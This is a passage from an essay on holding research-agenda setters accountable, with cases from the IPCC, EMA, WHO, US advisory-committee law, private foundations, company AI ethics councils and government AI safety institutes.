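Grant and Keohane found that international organisations such as the World Bank, which critics often call unaccountable, are among the most constrained bodies in world politics. Similarly, in AI research, the UN panel gives no grants but faces a review that could end it, while a private foundation can direct hundreds of millions of dollars without comparable review.

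Reputation is the only mechanism that applies to every body in the table, but it works unevenly. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dump the Brent Spar, an oil installation, at sea, and claimed that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that this was a great overestimate, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. Grant and Keohane argue that false alarms harm a weak group, because others stop listening to it, more than they harm a group whose credibility survives its mistakes. An error may therefore do less harm to the organisers of a famous letter than to unknown organisers.

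People also need some power of their own to hold a body to account. The patient can damage the foundation's reputation only if a journalist or campaign group takes up her complaint, and they may not choose the most serious complaints.

### An outside review of the climate panel

The IPCC, the international climate panel, shows how much an outside evaluation can change. In early 2010 errors came to light in its latest report, including a widely publicised mistake about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. The IPCC took more than a month to issue an official statement, which did not say whether there had been an error. In March the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures.

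A committee of 12 experts took public evidence, interviewed participants and published its report at the end of August, under a $950,000 contract with the UN's environment programme. InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) judged the panel's work successful overall but recommended major changes:

- The panel should set formal criteria for choosing its leaders and authors.
- Authors should explain how they arrived at their ratings of certainty, and document that they had considered the full range of serious views, even those they left out.
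- Review editors should make sure that the text reflected genuine controversies.
- The chair and the heads of the working groups should serve for one assessment only.
- A new executive committee should include three independent members, some of them from outside climate science.
- The panel should adopt a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy. It had none for its leaders and main authors, although critics had questioned the chair's work for energy companies.

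The review committee could not impose any of this. The panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in November 2011 and set up an executive committee, but the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, in the post since 2002, stayed until 2015. Under the policy (IPCC (2011), since amended), a committee of the panel's own elected leaders and two lawyers from its parent UN bodies decides whether those leaders have conflicts. Members must step aside from their own cases, but the committee is still less independent than a committee of outsiders would be.

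The episode is good evidence that an outside review can change a body's rules within two years, but weaker evidence that the new rules improved the reports, because nobody can compare them with reports written under the old rules. The panel's leaders also requested the review after a public scandal. A foundation may never face that pressure, so its trustees would have to commit in advance to a review every few years and to publishing the results.

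### Do published reasons, recorded dissent and fixed terms work?

Publishing reasons helps outsiders criticise a ranking, but it doesn't always improve the decision. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this and found that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If people know what view the audience wants them to take, they tend to shift towards that view. If they have already decided, they mostly defend their choice.

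Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, but it suggests how the foundation could use published reasons. The trustees would announce their criteria before reading any proposals, and they would know from the start that a council with mixed views would question them. A justification written after the vote, for a donor who is known to favour the control programme, would probably do little to improve the choice.

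The reasons also have to be specific enough to challenge. The InterAcademy Council found that some climate authors had given "high confidence" ratings to statements so vague that they were hard to refute. Trustees could make the same mistake by writing that a topic is "of great importance to society", which would fit both of their programmes.

Publishing records of a committee's debates can discourage dissent, as economists have found at the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that detailed transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more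 conformity in the transcripts, but concluded that greater discipline, such as better preparation, probably outweighed it.

An AI panel that published how its members split could avoid some of this conformity by keeping its discussions private. Members could then try out an unpopular argument without the press reporting it.

The evidence on fixed terms is indirect. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that after leading life scientists died in mid-career, researchers who had not worked with them published about 8% more in those scientists' fields, and this work was unusually likely to be highly cited. Prominent scientists may therefore discourage newcomers without meaning to. A trustee who leaves after one term stays in the field, so her departure would probably have a smaller effect. Fixed terms can also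 weaken accountability, because a trustee with a three-year term may leave before anyone can tell whether her largest grant was a mistake.

### Disclosure and recusal

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, publishes its experts' declared interests. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes some of its experts' interests, and the IPCC keeps nearly all of its experts' declarations of interests confidential. The table compares the *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) with the WHO's guidelines and the IPCC's policy.

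| | European Medicines Agency | World Health Organization | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Current interests, and some from the past three years | The past four years | Current interests only |
| Who assesses the declarations | The agency's secretariat | Staff of the unit that runs the meeting | Working-group leaders for authors; the conflict-of-interest committee for the panel's leaders |
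| What the public can see | All experts' declarations and CVs; restrictions, in the minutes | Conflicts of experts allowed to take part, in the meeting's report | Only conflicts that the panel tolerates as an exception |
| What can follow | A ban, or exclusion from some topics | Partial or total exclusion | Giving up the interest, recusal or exclusion |

The EMA's rules are the strictest. A current employee or shareholder of a drug company can't take part in any of the agency's work, and a former employee can't work on that company's drugs for three years. A scientist whose laboratory receives a company grant can still sit on a committee but can't lead the assessment of that company's drugs. Members who intend to take a job with a company must report it immediately, even before signing a contract, and the agency then removes them from its work. A similar rule would matter at government AI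 institutes, because the companies they test may offer jobs to their staff.

At the WHO, the staff who want an expert at their meeting also decide whether her interests disqualify her, although they can consult the ethics office. The organisation partly compensates by asking outsiders about interests it may have missed. For example, WHO (2025) published the name and short biography of a proposed adviser on antibiotics and invited comments by a deadline in March. If the WHO lets an expert with a conflict take part, it must disclose the conflict in the meeting's report, according to the text in KEI's *WHO Conflict of Interest Guidelines*. Practice may fall short of these rules. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Reporting of declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines*, examined guidelines published since 2007 and concluded that the reporting could be improved.

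The IPCC's approach protects volunteers' privacy and limits their paperwork. But outsiders have to trust the IPCC to judge its own members, and it destroys the forms five years after each round of assessment. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN's AI panel for publishing no individual declarations and want it to follow the EMA's example.

The academies that told the IPCC to be rigorous about conflicts of interest are less strict with their own panels. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, dated January 2026, rejects rigid standards because a position that creates a conflict can also bring useful knowledge. It gives national academies a checklist to consider when they nominate candidates, but doesn't ask them to return it. Prospective members only sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts.

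Disclosure alone can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the volunteer's estimate was too high suggested about $20 if this incentive was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough to correct for the bias. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the volunteers had been warned. Experts on a real panel have reputations to protect, so the effect could be smaller, but the experiment is a good reason to combine disclosure with recusal.

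Legal accountability gives the EMA's rules more force. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how the agency handled its experts' competing interests, in a case where companies had objected to experts with links to a rival. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) reports that the agency then annulled advice it had received on 11 March about Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug. The annulment was unrelated to the drug itself but delayed its approval process. The agency later tightened its policy after a consultation that drew 35 comments, according to EMA's *Handling conflict of interests*.

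Some of those affected thought the new rules went too far. BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents biomedical societies, warned that the agency could lose highly qualified experts and receive worse advice. EFA, a European patients' federation, feared that the agency would exclude patient representatives because they had also advised drug companies on what patients need. The French drug bulletin Prescrire replied that it is a myth that competing interests prove expertise.

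Prescrire is right that a company contract doesn't make anyone an expert, but the patients' worry is harder to dismiss. Few patient representatives are experienced, and a company may have consulted one because she knows the disease well. When expertise is rare, the EMA lets someone with a conflict of interest testify as an "expert witness", who answers questions but takes no part in the deliberations.

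The same solution would suit AI research agendas, where nearly every specialist has something to gain. The IPCC distinguishes bias, a strongly held view, from a conflict of interest, where someone could gain directly and materially from the result. It manages bias by including people with different views. But an expert on loss of control who helps the foundation rank topics may both hold a strong view and lead a laboratory that would apply for the $20 million. The trustees could hear her evidence and then vote without her, much as the James Lind Alliance does with researchers who don't treat patients.

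### Balance and open meetings under US law

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 made some of these practices compulsory for outside committees that advise federal agencies. It requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced in its points of view. With some exceptions, agencies must announce meetings in advance, open them to the public and make the committee's papers available. Most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

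Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and it did most of its early work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission, which then had to open its meetings. In March 2021 the commission recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It isn't clear whether the open meetings changed the recommendations, but they let people object before the commission finished its work.

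The requirement for balance is harder to enforce, because the law doesn't list the points of view that a committee must include. A committee on AI priorities could have equal numbers of people from industry and universities, all of whom put extreme risks first.

Officials can also use rules about independence to change which views a committee hears. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees, but did not bar employees of the companies it regulated. Federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020. A similar rule in AI could exclude everyone with a government grant but still allow company employees to serve.

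### Should private foundations have to answer to anyone?

The Act does not cover private foundations, which worry the political theorist Rob Reich more than most other charities do. In *Just Giving* (2018), he argues that they exercise public power without the usual controls of elections and markets, and that grant applicants have good reason not to criticize them openly. In the United States, a foundation can also last forever, and tax deductions make the public share its cost. For example, if a donor taxed at 35% gives $10 million and deducts all of it, her tax bill falls by $3.5 million. She alone chooses the cause, but other taxpayers have to make up that sum or accept fewer public services.

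Reich still defends foundations, partly because this freedom lets them make discoveries. Companies need profits and politicians need to win elections, so both tend to avoid experiments that might take 20 years or offend people. A foundation can pay for such experiments and show the public the results, and the public can then decide through government whether to adopt the ideas tested. AI safety research fits this fairly well, because private donors were paying for it years before governments set up institutes.

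Reich's argument is a strong one for letting trustees choose unpopular projects, but trustees who rely on it should publish their failures as well as their successes, because the public can't learn from experiments whose failures are hidden. The argument also assumes that many foundations are trying different things, so it gives less support to a single funder that supplies most of a field's money year after year, as Coefficient Giving does according to the available estimates.

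Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which stop a body from acting until somebody else agrees. A foundation could act without outside permission and still face an independent review every three years. The review would have no legal power over the grants, but trustees who had promised to respond in public would find it awkward to ignore.

### Forums that companies created

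AI companies have also set up outside bodies to advise them. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council on the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

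The employees had more influence than the council would have had, because they could embarrass Google and were hard to replace, as in the campaign against Project Maven, while the council could only have given advice. The council could never have held Google to account, because Google had chosen its members and subject and could end it whenever it became inconvenient. Still, some people regretted that Google had given up on a group with varied political views, and a council whose members all agreed with the staff would have been a poor substitute.

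The Partnership on AI gave outsiders a more permanent place. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and universities and campaign groups later joined. In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned. It said that civil society had a shrinking role in the partnership, and that it had not seen membership lead companies to change their attitudes or consult civil society groups systematically. Access Now and the partnership also disagreed about facial recognition, which Access Now wanted to ban when it enables mass surveillance.

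Access Now's departure was a form of peer accountability, because the partnership's credibility depended partly on having critics as members. But the companies lost little, and Access Now gave up its chance to argue with them from inside. Other campaign groups stayed, perhaps because they valued that chance more. A departure would hurt the companies more if they had agreed in advance to publish their replies to members' recommendations, since a group that left could point to each recommendation they had rejected. Somebody would still need to enforce such promises, as OpenAI's unfulfilled offer of computing power to its safety team suggests.

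### Delay and caution

Accountability takes time, and some of the work it requires achieves little. Several governments opened drafts of the IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007, to anyone interested. The drafts drew 90,000 comments, and the authors had to document a response to each one. The InterAcademy Council thought this left them too little time for the important comments. It proposed that review editors choose the main issues for detailed replies, with brief replies to other substantive points and none to editorial corrections. The foundation could handle objections to its agenda in the same way, provided that someone other than the trustees chose the main issues.

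The threat of sanctions can also make trustees too cautious. Suppose a trustee can fund a safe project with a 90% chance of producing 1 unit of public benefit, or a bold one with a 10% chance of producing 20 units. The bold project is better for the public on average, producing 2 units compared with 0.9. But if the council removes any trustee whose project fails, she has a 90% chance of keeping her seat with the safe project and only a 10% chance with the bold one, so she will probably choose the safe one.

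The council could correct this by examining her reasons and judging many projects together. If the foundation funded ten independent bold projects, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Their expected benefit would be 20 units, compared with 9 for ten safe ones. The control programme's successes are hard to observe, so the council would have to judge it by whether the trustees had good reasons and whether the research answered their questions.

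### When elected governments redirect research

Government institutes are subject to more of the seven mechanisms than the other bodies, and two of them changed direction in 2025 after political decisions. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and it had concentrated on advanced AI from the beginning. But the government also said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

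The change in the United States went further. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the American AI safety institute, had sent new terms to the institute's outside research partners. The agency had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it expected of partners, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Under earlier terms, it had encouraged research on discriminatory behaviour related to race, gender and other traits. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation and censorship.

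Critics of political control can use these cases to argue that accountability makes research agendas less reliable. A study of discrimination in hiring may take five years, while a new government can change priorities in a few weeks. Researchers who expect this may avoid politically risky topics even if nobody tells them to. A private foundation could have continued the work because it doesn't answer to voters.

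The opposing argument is that elections are supposed to change priorities. The American voters who chose the new government had at least as good a claim to influence public research as the officials who wrote the earlier terms. Anyone who thinks publicly funded research should answer to the public must accept that the public will sometimes choose differently. An institute that could ignore every election would be as unaccountable to voters as a foundation, while spending taxpayers' money.

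Grant and Keohane describe two kinds of delegation that help to separate legitimate direction from interference. An agent should do what those who appointed her want. A trustee has duties of her own and may have to resist the people who appointed her, as a judge does when they want her to bend the law. A government institute can reasonably act as an agent when it divides its budget between security and fairness. It should act as a trustee when it designs tests and reports results. Ministers could then stop paying for research on discrimination, but they could not tell the institute to remove an inconvenient result from completed research.

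An instruction to reduce "ideological bias" sets a priority, but it also suggests which results the government would welcome, because someone has to decide which answers are ideological. A government that wanted to avoid the suspicion that it was steering results could publish its reasons for a change, ask for comments before the change took effect and let existing projects finish. Congress or Parliament could also set an institute's broad purposes in law, so that the government would need legislators' consent to drop one.

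None of this would help the patient in Lagos, who has no vote in either country. If American voters lose interest in how chatbots treat Yoruba speakers, she may have to rely on her own government or a foundation to pay for the research.
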